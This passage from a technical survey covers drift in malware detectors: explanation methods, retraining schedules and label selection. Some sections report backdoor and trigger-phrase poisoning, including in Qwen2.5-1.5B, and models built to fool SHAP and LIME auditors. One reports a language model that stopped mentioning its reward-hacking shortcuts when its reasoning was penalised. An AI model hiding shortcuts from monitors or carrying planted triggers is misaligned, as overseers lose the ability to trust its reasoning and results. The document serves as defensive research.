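XPE's weak point is its assumption that the shift doesn't change the labels. Decker and colleagues prove that the estimated error, on a scale from 0 to 1, is off by at most twice the largest change in any label's probability. If the probabilities change by at most two percentage points, the estimate is off by at most four. The assumption holds for a dirty camera lens, because a photographed digit remains the same digit, but not for concept drift. The music-service results of Leest and colleagues followed the same pattern. Attackers could also make malware resemble ordinary software, and XPE might then pair a malicious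 file with an old benign one and copy the wrong label.

To test XPE, Decker and colleagues damaged images artificially, so they knew how each one had originally looked. They restored groups of pixels and measured how much the model's error fell. They calculated how closely the drop correlated with the share of the error that XPE had assigned to those pixels. They call this correlation shift-faithfulness, and a perfect method would score 1. The table averages their results over eight kinds of damage, including fog, spatter and changes in brightness.

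| Images | XPE | Change in attributions | Attributions of shifted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Clothing | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Organ scans | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Comparing attributions was almost useless for finding the pixels that caused the errors. XPE did much better, but a second test gave mixed results. In that test, the researchers removed the 5% of pixels that XPE ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much of the performance loss remained. The remaining loss was 20% for clothing and 37% for digits, but 96% for chest X-rays.

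XPE was also much weaker on data in tables, which most malware detectors use. Decker and colleagues marked a quarter of the values in one column as missing and filled them in with the column's average, as many systems do automatically. In seven of eight tests, the correlation between XPE's result and the actual damage was 0.12 or lower. XPE still beat both simpler methods every time, but this evidence is too weak for a team to name a cause from it alone.

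XPE was more useful for recognising a new population. Decker and colleagues trained a model to identify spoken digits using only men's voices, then tested it on groups that were 0%, 50% and 100% women. As the share of women rose, XPE attributed more of the shift's effect to the frequencies that distinguish men's voices from women's. The simpler methods showed no such trend.

### What changed in malware

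Haque and colleagues used SHAP to track which features mattered most to an Android malware detector on the LAMDA dataset. For each month, they explained the scores of 100 apps and listed the 100 most important features. They compared consecutive lists by Jaccard distance, which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. The distance was usually close to 0.9, so only about 18 of the 100 features stayed on the list from one month to the next.

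Some of this turnover may be due to chance. Many of LAMDA's 4,561 features are rare, so a feature might appear in one month's sample of 100 apps and be missing from the next. Comparing two samples from the same month would show how much the lists differ because of sampling alone. The lists were unusually similar around September 2017, even though the detectors performed badly that year, so stable explanations don't show that a detector is working well.

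Tracking malware families separately shows which ones changed. Haque and colleagues compared the features of ten families that appeared in every year of the dataset through 2024. Six, including airpush and plankton, changed little from year to year. Three others, umpay, fakeapp and dnotua, changed sharply, with a large jump around 2017–2018. A team that finds such a jump can ask analysts to examine one family instead of the whole stream.

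Another approach is to train a new, readable model on labelled files from each period and compare the models' rules. Because the rules are learned from labels, they can reveal a change in the correct answers that the attributions of a fixed model would miss. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (Jurečková and Jureček, 2026) applies this approach to six families of Windows malware. The RIPPER algorithm learns if-then rules that separate each family from benign files. The paper measures the distance between two sets of rules as the share of files on which they give different answers.

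For the company, an old rule might be "packed, with at least 4 calls into other programs' memory" and a new one "unsigned, with at least 4 calls". An analyst can see at once that the rule now checks for a missing signature instead of packing.

To measure how much rules vary by chance, Jurečková and Jureček split each original malware family in half and compared the rules from the two halves. They then compared the original rules with those for altered versions of the same malware. The method reported drift if the distance between two sets of rules was above the midpoint between the average distances in these two comparisons. It was right in 92% of 480 trials. It made no errors for two of the families, and its highest error rate was 22.5%, for DCRat.

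These results are probably optimistic. A program generated the altered malware specifically to evade a detector, so the change was abrupt and all the altered files had the same origin. The researchers also used drifted samples to set the alarm level, which a team that has not yet encountered drift would not have.

*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* describes a test on real malware that had changed over time. The researchers trained small decision trees on successive two-month windows of EMBER2024, a dataset of Windows files, and extracted their rules. They counted how often each feature appeared in the rules, giving more weight to short rules, and checked whether changes in these counts predicted changes in accuracy in the next window.

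When the trees separated a family from benign files, the results were inconsistent. One measure of rule change had a correlation of 0.8 with the next change in accuracy for the family wacatac, but −0.85 for cosmu. Trees that separated one family from another gave more consistent results. The best measure had an average correlation of 0.42 and was positive for every family pair, ranging from 0.09 to 0.81. The researchers suggest that the stable features of benign files mask changes within a family. With two-week windows, the best average correlation was only 0.11.

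EMBER2024 covers 16 months, so each correlation is calculated from only a few windows. With six points, a rank correlation above 0.4 occurs by chance about one time in five. The consistent sign across family pairs is better evidence, but it supports using rule changes to guide an analyst, not to forecast accuracy.

Even a correctly identified feature may mean little to an investigator. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) proposes translating each file's most important features into known malware behaviours and comparing these with the behaviours that a separate analysis tool found in the same file. If the features suggest three behaviours, the tool lists five, and two appear on both lists, the agreement is 2 × 2 / (3 + 5) = 0.5. The paper also proposes shuffling the translation table to see how much agreement arises by chance.

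Alharbi and Syed published this design in November 2026, before running the tests, so there are no results yet. They caution that high agreement would make an explanation plausible but wouldn't show that the detector's decision was correct. Their plan also separates warnings about individual files from warnings about a whole week, so an analyst can review a few strange files without doubting the entire model.

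### From an alarm to a cause

A team can combine these methods into a procedure that starts with the checks that take the least work. The procedure depends on the attributions describing the model faithfully, which the team needs to check separately.

1. Hold everything else constant. Use the same detector, attribution software and reference averages for both periods, because updating the averages changes the attributions by itself. Split an ordinary month at random and compare the halves to see how much difference chance produces.
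2. Find out where and when the change began. Run the explanation shift detector separately for each office and file type, and for confirmed malware. Note the features with the largest coefficients and the first day on which they moved.
3. Check for a broken data pipeline. Typical signs are a sudden start, a feature stuck at zero or a date that matches a software update. Recompute the feature from stored copies of the files, using the old code. If the old values return, repair the pipeline and correct the faulty records before anyone trains on them.
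4. Check for a new population. If the shift disappears when the team compares files of the same type from the same office, the mix of files has probably changed. Label a random sample from the new group, since the detector may handle it perfectly well.
5. Look for new behaviour. If the shift remains within the same office and file type, label old and new files and compare the rules that separate malware from benign software. A change in benign files may come from a new development tool, while a change in one malware family suggests that its authors have revised it. A method such as CADE, which picks out individual drifting files, can help analysts decide where to look.
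6. Consider an attack. Suspicion should rise if only malicious files have changed, if the changes lower their scores, and if someone recently submitted many nearly identical files. Malware authors who tested their files elsewhere leave no such trail, so the team may never be able to tell an attack on its own detector from ordinary malware development. If an attack seems likely, keep the files and logs and stop showing scores to outsiders.
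7. Test the suspected cause on labelled errors. Restore the suspect feature to the values it had in similar old files and score the files again. Suppose the detector missed 40 malicious files and catches 32 of them after the team restores the number of calls. The change in calls then accounts for most of the errors, although the team still needs the earlier checks to say why it happened. If it catches only 3, the main cause lies elsewhere.

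Several causes can occur together, so the team should repeat the last test after each repair. If most of the errors remain and no attribution has changed, the team should check the labels and look for a change in the correct answers. If neither explains the errors, the team should record the cause as unknown.

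## Checking whether the explanations are still true

Attributions can trace an alarm to its cause only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model computed. Faithfulness is separate from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. An analyst would believe that a detector flagged a file for writing into other programs' memory, because malware often does that. If the detector had instead recognised the app market the file came from, as the detectors tested by Chow and colleagues did, this explanation would be plausible but unfaithful. An explanation that named the market would look absurd, but it would be faithful and would reveal a serious fault.

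A team can test whether attributions are faithful to the model by changing features and watching the score. Under the earlier formula, 5 + 20 × packed + 6 × calls, a packed file with 5 calls scores 55, and the attributions are 15 for packing and 18 for the calls. Replacing packing with its average value lowers the score by 15, and doing the same for the calls lowers it by 18, so the attributions pass. Attributions of 30 and 3 would have failed. When features interact, the drops don't match the attributions exactly, so testers check whether replacing the top-ranked features changes the score more than replacing random ones.

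Two attribution methods can both work as designed and still disagree. Suppose all packed files, and no others, have random-looking bytes, and the detector doesn't use the bytes. A method that fills in missing features independently gives packing 15 points and the bytes none. The variant that Chen and colleagues warned about, which fills them in from the known features, gives each feature 7.5, because random-looking bytes show that the file is packed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such disagreement is another reason to use the same attribution software when comparing two periods.

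### Altering an explanation while the prediction stays the same

Explanations can also be manipulated on purpose. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) summarises the early research. Ghorbani and colleagues showed in 2018 that a nearly invisible change to an input can greatly change the explanation of a neural network's prediction without changing the prediction itself. Dombrowski and colleagues reported similar results in 2019 and suggested ways to make explanations more robust.

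Such attacks are possible because many explanations of neural networks depend on the slope of the score, which is how fast the score changes as each input changes. A tiny change in an input can reverse the slope while the score stays the same. For example, if the score is sin(100x)/100, moving x from 0 to 0.0314 leaves the score at zero but changes the slope from 1 to −1. An explanation based on the slope would first show that x raises the score and then that x lowers it.

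*A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey by Pachl, Langer and colleagues of research up to March 2024, describes an attacker altering a CT scan so that the software gives the same diagnosis but highlights a different region. A radiologist might then take a biopsy from the wrong place. Most attacks in the survey require knowledge of the model's internals and of the explanation method, so developers and insiders are better placed to carry them out than outsiders.

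Slack and colleagues (2020) altered the model instead of the input. They imagined a company that wants to get a biased model past an auditor who uses SHAP or LIME. LIME is an older method that fits a simple formula to the model's answers around one case. Both methods query the model with altered copies of real cases, and many of these copies look unlike real data. The company can therefore add a hidden classifier that detects the copies, so that the model gives biased answers to real cases and harmless answers to the copies. In tests on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, the explanations attributed the model's answers to features unrelated to race.

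Chauhan and colleagues repeated this experiment and found that SHAP begins to mislead when the hidden classifier's F1 reaches about 0.5, but gets worse gradually. LIME stays reliable until about 0.75 and then fails quickly. Their defence, SHLIME, multiplies the two methods' values for each feature. Its accuracy stayed above 0.8 until F1 reached about 0.75, then declined more gradually than LIME's.

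These results are encouraging, but they come from attacks designed for SHAP or LIME. Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not build an attack for SHLIME, so their test has the same weakness as testing a guardrail on old attacks. Multiplication also gives an attacker an obvious target, because if either method assigns race a value of zero, the product is zero whatever the other method finds. They also did not test whether SHLIME works as well as SHAP at explaining models that weren't built to fool explanation methods.

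### Two models that pass every prediction test alike

Shakhovska and colleagues prove that prediction-based checks are not enough, a result they call the separation theorem. It covers accuracy, calibration, coverage and every other measure that can be calculated from the inputs, correct answers and model outputs in the certification data, which is the data used to approve the model.

The proof constructs two models that differ only in a feature that is always zero in the certification data. Suppose this feature records whether a file contains a certain code library, and no file had it when the company approved the detector:

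Model A: score = 5 + 20 × packed + 6 × calls

Model B: score = 5 + 20 × packed + 6 × calls − 40 × library

On the certification data, the last term of Model B is always zero, so the two models give every file the same score and no test based on those scores can distinguish them. Once malware authors start using the library, a packed file with 5 calls still scores 55 under Model A but only 15 under Model B, below the alarm threshold of 30.

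In the general theorem, a large enough planted weight can produce any chosen gap in the explanations, and the later loss of accuracy can be anything below 50 percentage points. Shakhovska and colleagues checked the construction with a simple model and a planted weight of 8. The two models made identical predictions on the certification data, but the altered model's accuracy fell from 82% to 41% as the hidden feature became active.

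The hidden feature does not have to be exactly zero in the certification data. If it varies slightly, the predictions differ slightly, and the difference shrinks as the variation does. In a test where the feature's standard deviation was up to 0.1, coverage differed by less than 0.005, while the gap in explanations stayed near 0.4.

The explanation in this theorem is the model's sensitivity to each feature, which for a linear model is the feature's weight. Ordinary Shapley values would not reveal the problem, because the library's value never differs from its average on the certification data, making its share −40 × (0 − 0) = 0. An auditor has to look at the weight itself. The paper uses "fidelity" to mean how closely a model's sensitivities match those of a reference model, which is different from faithfulness as defined above. A perfectly faithful explanation of Model B would therefore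 still have low fidelity.

Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against this failure before the shift requires access to its internals. A company that can only send files to a supplier's model would need the supplier or an independent auditor to inspect it. However, the theorem covers only predictions on the certification data, so a customer who can submit invented files could add the library to one and see the score drop by 40. This test is practical for a short list of known features, but not if the trigger is a secret phrase. The theorem also doesn't apply to monitors that see the data after the shift.

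The proof shows that such pairs of models exist but, as Shakhovska and colleagues note, does not estimate how common they are. An attacker might create such a pair by planting training data, but one can also arise by accident. If an input is always zero in the training data, the examples provide no information about how to adjust a neural network's weights on that input, so they may keep their random starting values.

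### What the experiments add

Shakhovska and colleagues tested whether explanations and predictions fail separately on real data, using 30,066 messages from 11 Telegram channels that report on war. They trained a linear model on messages from January 2026 to predict from a message's text whether people would forward it often or rarely. They then tested it on messages from later months, varying the number of training messages. They required coverage of at least 88% and a distance of at most 0.20 between the model's weights and a reference set of weights, where 0 means the two sets have the same proportions.

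With 2,400 training messages, coverage fell from 93% in January to 82% by May. The weights barely moved, as expected, because the model did not change. With only 300 training messages, coverage passed at 91%, but the distance failed at 0.33. The same pattern appeared in 36,642 Reddit posts about climate. In another test, removing the smallest 70% of the weights to save computing power raised the distance to 0.26, while coverage remained at 88%. A team that compresses a model can therefore change how it reaches its answers without failing a coverage test.

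The explanations stayed faithful to the model throughout, because a linear model's attributions can be calculated exactly. The distance shows that the model had come to rely on different features, which may or may not be a problem.

In the attack experiment, the researchers planted a rare cue in training messages that people had forwarded often, then added the cue to other messages. As the share of planted examples rose, the model misclassified up to 88% of these messages as popular, compared with 28% without planting. Coverage stayed at 90%, and accuracy on the validation data rose from 73% to 89% because the cue made the task easier. The distance between the weights rose with the attack's success, but only from 0.10 to 0.18, which would have been too little to trigger the study's alarm. The changes in individual features were more informative, because half of the 20 largest increases belonged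 to the cue.

The explanation check failed completely on a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. With a trigger phrase planted in 20% of one class of training messages, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, while coverage on clean messages stayed between 88% and 90%. The attributions did not reveal the attack either, because the researchers calculated them on messages without the phrase, and an explanation of a clean input does not show how the model would respond to a trigger. They ran each poisoning level only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

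### Advice that an update breaks

A counterfactual explanation tells people how to get a different decision by describing a change to their case that would change the model's answer. Suppose a bank refuses a loan applicant who earns 31,000 and explains that an income of 35,000 would be enough. The applicant takes a better job and reapplies eight months later with exactly that income. By then, the bank has retrained its model on newer loans, and the new model requires 37,000. The bank refuses again, although its explanation was correct for the old model and the applicant now earns the income it specified.

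Advice to make only the smallest change needed for acceptance is fragile because it puts the applicant right at the boundary between refusal and acceptance. If that boundary is as likely to rise as to fall in the next model, about half of such advice will fail.

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compared methods for giving more durable advice. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 changed versions of each network, using eight kinds of change, including new training data, a different architecture, a new random starting point and small changes to the weights. They then checked whether the original advice still worked. The table shows six of the nine configurations tested, on applications for home-equity credit and on breast tumour measurements. The size of the recommended change is the average per feature, relative to how much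 that feature normally varies.

| Method | How it chooses the advice | Credit: advice that survives | Credit: size of change | Tumours: advice that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | Finds a nearby case that the current model accepts | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | Copies a similar accepted case | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% |
| APΔS | Tests small random changes to the model's weights | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% |
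| BetaRCE | Tests 32 models retrained on resampled data | 97.8% | 0.92 | 97.0% |
| RNCE | Checks every weight change within a small limit | 99.2% | 0.95 | 98.5% |
| RobX, balanced | Moves towards accepted cases where the model's answers are stable | 100.0% | 0.96 | 99.9% |

Each kind of change altered at most 5% of the networks' predictions on average, but Wachter's advice on credit failed almost half the time. So a bank whose old and new models agree on 95% of predictions can't assume that 95% of its advice still holds.

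The most durable advice usually requires people to change more, although APΔS is an exception on the credit data. A guarantee also has to cover the kind of update that is planned. On the tumour data, 94% of APΔS's advice remained valid after small changes to the weights, but only 11% did after retraining from a new random starting point. Such retraining can produce a model with similar predictions but very different weights, and the guarantee does not cover changes that large.

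Kostrzewa and Zięba did not test whether anyone could follow the advice, and a patient can't change a tumour's measurements. The survival rates only describe how the models behave, so a bank would still have to exclude advice that applicants can't carry out.

Other methods look for advice that works for many possible models. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses a group of models and lets the user set the minimum average probability of acceptance. *ElliCE* (2026) considers models that fit the data almost equally well and calculates the worst case over an approximation of that set. If the bank's plausible models had income requirements from 34,000 to 38,000, the worst-case advice would be to earn 38,000. An applicant who followed it would meet the income requirement of all those models, but would have to earn 3,000 more than the current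 model requires.

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes an employer whose model favours applicants with a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If the employer recommends more activity, applicants can use tools that generate it automatically. Activity then no longer indicates skill, and the retrained model stops rewarding it. Advice to get a master's degree is likely to keep working because studying for one improves the applicant's skills.

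König and colleagues tested this with a simulation based on college admissions data, in which a third of the retraining data came from people who had followed the advice. After retraining, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for ordinary counterfactual advice but did not fall for advice that improved applicants' actual qualifications. The size of the drop partly reflects the simulation's design, because the researchers made it easier to change a sign of ability than to improve the ability itself. They also proved that advice to improve a real qualification can sometimes fail, though this did not happen in their experiments.

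### When a model writes out its reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. People read this text as an explanation, and developers use it to look for misconduct, but it can be unfaithful too. A common test is to check whether the reasoning mentions reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. If its reasoning doesn't mention the shortcut, it leaves out an important part of how the model got the answer.

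Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid the penalty by no longer mentioning its shortcuts. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the detailed results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common.

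If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to 46, and admitted ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted only admitted shortcuts would have shown a decrease while the total increased.

In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often, which suggests that the penalty caused the change in the other run. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply to other systems. Google cites the result to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Even at the start, the model left out 11.2% of its shortcuts, so reasoning that mentioned no shortcut was never proof that the model hadn't taken one.

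### Checks to repeat

A shift can make an explanation method unreliable on new kinds of cases even though the model is the same. After each one, the team should:

- Repeat the replacement test on a few hundred recent files, separately for each important file type. If replacing the five top-ranked features moves the score little more than replacing five random ones, analysts should stop relying on the attributions for that type.
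- List the features that never varied in the certification data but have now begun to. Score the affected files again with those features set back to their old values. A large difference means that the detector's answers depend on a feature that nobody tested.

An update changes the model itself, so the team should also do the following before release:

- Explain the same files with the old and new models, using the same method and reference averages. Investigate the individual features whose influence grew most, because a small overall distance can hide a planted cue.
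- Inspect the weights on features that never vary in the training data, or remove those features. If the supplier doesn't allow access to the weights, submit invented files in which the features do vary.
- Compare the explanations with the scores of real files that differ mainly in one important feature. A model built to recognise the altered copies used by SHAP or LIME would treat these files normally, which could expose a false explanation.
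- Run the new model on all advice that people may still be following. If a bank has 400 such recommendations and the new model would reject 60 of them, it can honour the old terms for a fixed period or warn those applicants before they spend money on following the advice.
- For a language model, find shortcuts by examining its code and actions, then count how many it mentioned in its reasoning. Compare that share with the previous version's. If it has fallen, check whether any part of the training rewarded or penalised the wording of the reasoning.

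## Deciding when to retrain and what to label

Once a team knows what changed and can trust its explanations, it has to decide whether a new model is worth the expense and risk. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) considers computing time, the work experts do to collect and clean the data and deploy the model, and the new faults any new model may bring. Waiting also costs money, because an outdated detector tends to miss more malware every month.

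### A schedule, an alarm or continuous updates

A team can retrain at fixed intervals, whenever a test detects drift, or continuously, after each newly labelled file. A fixed schedule is easy to plan, but it leads to unnecessary retraining when the data is stable and late retraining when it changes suddenly. Retraining on detected drift can avoid both problems, although drift tests often respond to harmless changes. Regol and colleagues found that policies which retrain after every detected shift do well when retraining is cheap. They retrain far too often when it is expensive, because the drift test does not factor in cost.

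Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) point out in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* that continuous updating takes more resources than retraining once on a whole batch. It also needs a constant supply of labels. DroidEvolver, an Android detector, avoided this need by using its own predictions as labels, but other researchers later found that its mistakes quickly contaminated its training data.

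In August 2026, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues compared three retraining policies in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*. They used 23,190 malicious Android apps from five families, and the models had to tell one family from another. The researchers sorted each family's apps by date into batches of 50, with 30 for training and 20 for testing. They either kept the model from the first batch throughout, trained a new model on every batch, or trained a new model only when a drift test raised an alarm.

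They tried three drift tests. The best overall uses a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the apps in one batch. It raises an alarm if the ratio of apps outside the boundary to apps inside it changes too much in a later batch. The other two use clustering and MMD. The table shows a neural network's average accuracy over 20 pairs of families, and roughly how many retrainings each policy would require for a family with the average of 92 batches.

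| Policy | Accuracy | Retrainings |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 82.5% | 0 |
| Retrain on every batch | 96.7% | 91 |
| Retrain after a one-class SVM alarm | 94.9% | 32 |
| Retrain after a clustering alarm | 94.8% | 38 |
| Retrain after an MMD alarm | 93.8% | 28 |

Retraining only when the one-class SVM raised an alarm achieved 87% of the gain from retraining after every batch, with about a third of the retrainings. Over 92 batches, retraining every time would prevent about 66 more errors in 3,680 test predictions, or roughly one for each of the 59 extra retrainings. A real detector handles far more files between updates, so each extra retraining would prevent more errors.

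The study did not test a schedule that retrains on every third batch, which would need about as few retrainings as the alarms triggered. The results therefore show that a team can retrain less often with little loss of accuracy, but they do not show that retraining after an alarm works better than retraining on a fixed schedule. The accuracy figures are also optimistic, because the researchers assumed that correct labels were available immediately and tuned each model on its own test apps, as the batches were too small to set any aside. Some of the dates are doubtful too, since the earliest app in one family is dated 2005, three years before the first Android phone went on sale.

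### A simple cost model

Suppose each retraining costs R, and the damage from an outdated detector grows steadily after each release. After t months, the company is losing a × t a month more than it would with a fresh model. If it retrains every T months, the losses over one interval add up to aT²/2. The average monthly cost is therefore

R/T + aT/2

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

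T = √(2R/a)

Suppose each retraining costs $20,000, a missed malicious file costs $500 on average, and the detector misses 20 more files a month for every month since its last update. Then a = 20 × $500 = $10,000, and the best interval is √(40,000/10,000) = 2 months. At that interval, the company pays an average of $10,000 a month for retraining and loses an average of $10,000 a month to the extra missed files.

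The estimates don't have to be very accurate. Retraining every month or every four months would cost $25,000 a month instead of $20,000. If the true value of a is twice the estimate, the chosen interval costs only 6% more than the best one.

Real damage rarely grows in a straight line, so Regol and colleagues use a more general version. They add up the cost of errors and the cost of retraining over a fixed period, then look for the set of retraining dates with the lowest total. What matters is the ratio

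α = c / (eN)

where c is the cost of a retraining, e the cost of an error and N the number of predictions per period. For the company, α is 20,000 / (500 × 10,000) = 0.004, if a false alarm costs as much as a missed file. A retraining then pays for itself if the reductions in the monthly error rate add up to more than 0.4 percentage points before the next one.

Future error rates are unknown, so the method forecasts them. It uses the performance of earlier models on later data, usually from only 10 to 20 models, to predict the error of both the current model and models that haven't been trained yet. It also accounts for the uncertainty of each forecast. On five real and two synthetic datasets, it consistently did better than existing methods, including policies based on drift alarms.

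### When attackers respond to each release

The square-root formula assumes that *a* doesn't depend on the schedule. That may be reasonable when customers' habits change slowly, but attackers may start working on a new model as soon as it appears, and work faster if they expect it to be replaced soon.

Suppose attackers always raise the extra damage to $40,000 a month by the time the next release arrives. The company starts by retraining every four months, so it measures a growth rate, *a*, of $10,000. By the formula, the best interval is two months, with a predicted total cost of $20,000 a month. But after the switch, the damage climbs to $40,000 in two months instead of four, so *a* doubles and the formula gives a shorter interval. If the company keeps measuring and recalculating, it ends up retraining every month.

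| Interval | Measured value of a | Retraining, per month | Average damage, per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $10,000 | $5,000 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| 2 months | $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 month | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $40,000 |

Each step looks right according to the latest measurements, yet the total cost rises from $25,000 to $40,000 a month. The attackers' response could also favour frequent releases. If they need a full month to get past each new model, a release every three weeks might keep most of them out. Forecasts from past models have the same weakness as the latest measurements, because those models faced attackers who were used to the old schedule.

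The company can find out which case applies by trying two retraining intervals and comparing how fast missed malware increases after each release. Until it knows, it can use the formula to set a maximum interval and retrain sooner if the error rate on labelled files exceeds the tolerance.

### Choosing which files to label

Every retraining policy needs fresh labels, which are scarce. *CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that more than 300,000 new malicious Android apps appear each month and that an analyst can review about 80 files a day. A labelling budget of 400 files a month is therefore about a week's work for one analyst. Active learning is meant to fill that budget with the files that will improve the next model most.

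The simplest method is uncertainty sampling, which picks the files whose scores are closest to the boundary between malicious and benign. If three files have a 97%, 52% and 8% chance of being malicious, the analyst labels the one at 52%. Chen, Ding and Wagner found this method hard to beat for malware. However, if the detector gives a new malware family confidently benign scores, those files may never reach an analyst.

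CADE looks for unfamiliar files instead. A neural network places each file in a space where files of the same class lie close together. CADE measures how far a new file is from the centre of each known class and compares this with the usual distance for that class. Suppose files in one class typically lie 4 units from the centre, with a spread of 0.5. A new file 6 units away gets a score of (6 − 4)/0.5 = 4 for that class. The file's final score is its lowest across all classes. Files with high final scores go to the analysts.

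Chen, Ding and Wagner found that CADE struggles when most apps are benign, as they are in practice. In one test, a similar network placed about half the apps of a new malware family in or near the benign region. Their own method, which later papers call HCC (hierarchical contrastive classifier), trains the network with three goals:

- files from the same malware family should be very close together;
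- files from different malware families should be fairly close, as should any two benign files;
- malicious and benign files should be far apart.

A new family is then more likely to land near other malware.

HCC scores a file by assuming the detector's label is correct and checking how well it fits the file's labelled neighbours. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, give a version of the formula in which neighbours with the same label should be within a squared distance of 10, and those with the other label at least 20 away. For example, if the detector labels a file benign with 90% confidence, but the average squared distance is 14 to its benign neighbours and 12 to its malicious ones, the file gets 4 points for being too far from the benign files, 8 for being too close to the malicious ones and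 10.5 for the detector's uncertainty. The total is 22.5, whereas a typical benign file would score close to zero.

In a test on apps from 2012 to 2018, a detector that was never retrained missed 38% of malware on average. With 200 labels a month, the best earlier selection method reduced this to 14% and HCC reduced it to 9%. HCC also found the malware family that accounted for the most misses, which the earlier method had not found.

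*Transcending Transcend* (2020) introduced Transcendent, which uses a conformal test to compare each new file with a set of labelled files that the detector did not train on. If the detector calls a file benign, Transcendent counts how many of the benign files in that set look at least as unusual. If 30 out of 1,000 do, the file's credibility is 3%. Its designers meant it for selective classification, in which a model declines to decide the cases on which it is least reliable, so a file with credibility below a set limit gets no automatic verdict. Chen, Ding and Wagner adapted the test to choose files for labelling.

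### Learning from the files nobody labels

Even with a good selection method, most new files never get a label. CITADEL uses some of them anyway. It describes each app by a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app asks for permission to send text messages, and then works as follows:

1. Make a slightly altered copy of an unlabelled app by flipping each feature with a probability of 1%. With LAMDA's 4,561 features, that changes about 46 of them.
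2. Ask the current model to classify this copy. If it is at least 95% confident, treat its answer as a provisional label.
3. Make a second copy with a 5% chance of flipping each feature, or about 228 changes, and train the model to give the same answer for it.

If the second copy has lost a familiar sign of malware, the model has to learn from the app's other features, which may include those of newer malware. The 95% limit keeps out many wrong provisional labels, but not those the model is confident in.

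CITADEL chooses which apps analysts should label by adding three numbers, each rescaled from 0 to 1: how close the app is to the decision boundary, how far it is from the nearest labelled app, and how low the model's confidence is. With only two classes, the first and third contain the same information, so the score counts uncertainty twice and unfamiliarity once. For example, a model that is 90% confident in one class gives the other 10%, so the margin between them is always 80 points.

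The table shows average monthly F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. MORSE is an earlier method that also learns from unlabelled files. Haque and colleagues combined it with uncertainty sampling.

| Dataset | CITADEL, 50 labels a month | CITADEL, 400 labels | HCC, 400 labels | MORSE, 400 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph | 90.1 | 93.5 | 92.4 | 90.6 |
| AndroZoo, 2019–2021 | 72.7 | 82.7 | 75.5 | 78.4 |
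| LAMDA | 70.9 | 77.7 | 43.0 | 64.5 |
| LAMDA apps with MaMaDroid features | 30.9 | 44.9 | 30.0 | 36.0 |

CITADEL did best on all four datasets, but its large lead over HCC on LAMDA is hard to trust. HCC wrongly flagged 90% of benign apps in that test, although it flagged under 2% when the researchers did not retrain it. This looks more like a problem with the retraining setup than a fair measure of HCC. CITADEL also took only 96 seconds for one round of training and one of retraining on 100,000 apps, compared with 2,312 seconds for HCC. This speed lowers R in the cost model.

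Most of CITADEL's benefit on LAMDA came from labelling the apps the model was least certain about. Its F1 was 30.9 without retraining and 36.1 with 400 randomly chosen labels a month. It rose to 75.7 when analysts labelled the apps closest to the decision boundary, and the complete method added only two more points.

### Whether the errors are among the uncertain files

All these methods assume that many of the detector's errors are among the files they rank as most uncertain or unfamiliar. AURORA, the evaluation framework of Herzog and colleagues, tests that assumption. Its October 2026 revision covers ten Android malware classifiers and four configurations of Transcendent. There are 16 results because two classifiers, HCC and CADE, appear with two confidence scores each.

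The main dataset is an extended version of Hypercube. The researchers trained the classifiers on 67,953 apps from 2021, then gave them a fixed number of new labels (50, 100, 200 or 400) each month from January 2022. They used the first six months to set a threshold for when a classifier should decline to classify an app, and the results cover the next 30 months, to December 2024. They repeated every experiment five times.

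The score for a confidence ranking is the error rate among the most confident predictions, averaged over every possible cut-off. Suppose one of four predictions is wrong. If the wrong one has the lowest confidence, the error rates for the top one, two, three and four predictions are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25%, an average of 6.25%. If it has the highest confidence, they are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, an average of 52%. The excess error is the ranking's average minus the average for the best possible ranking, so it is 0 in the first case and about 46 points in the second.

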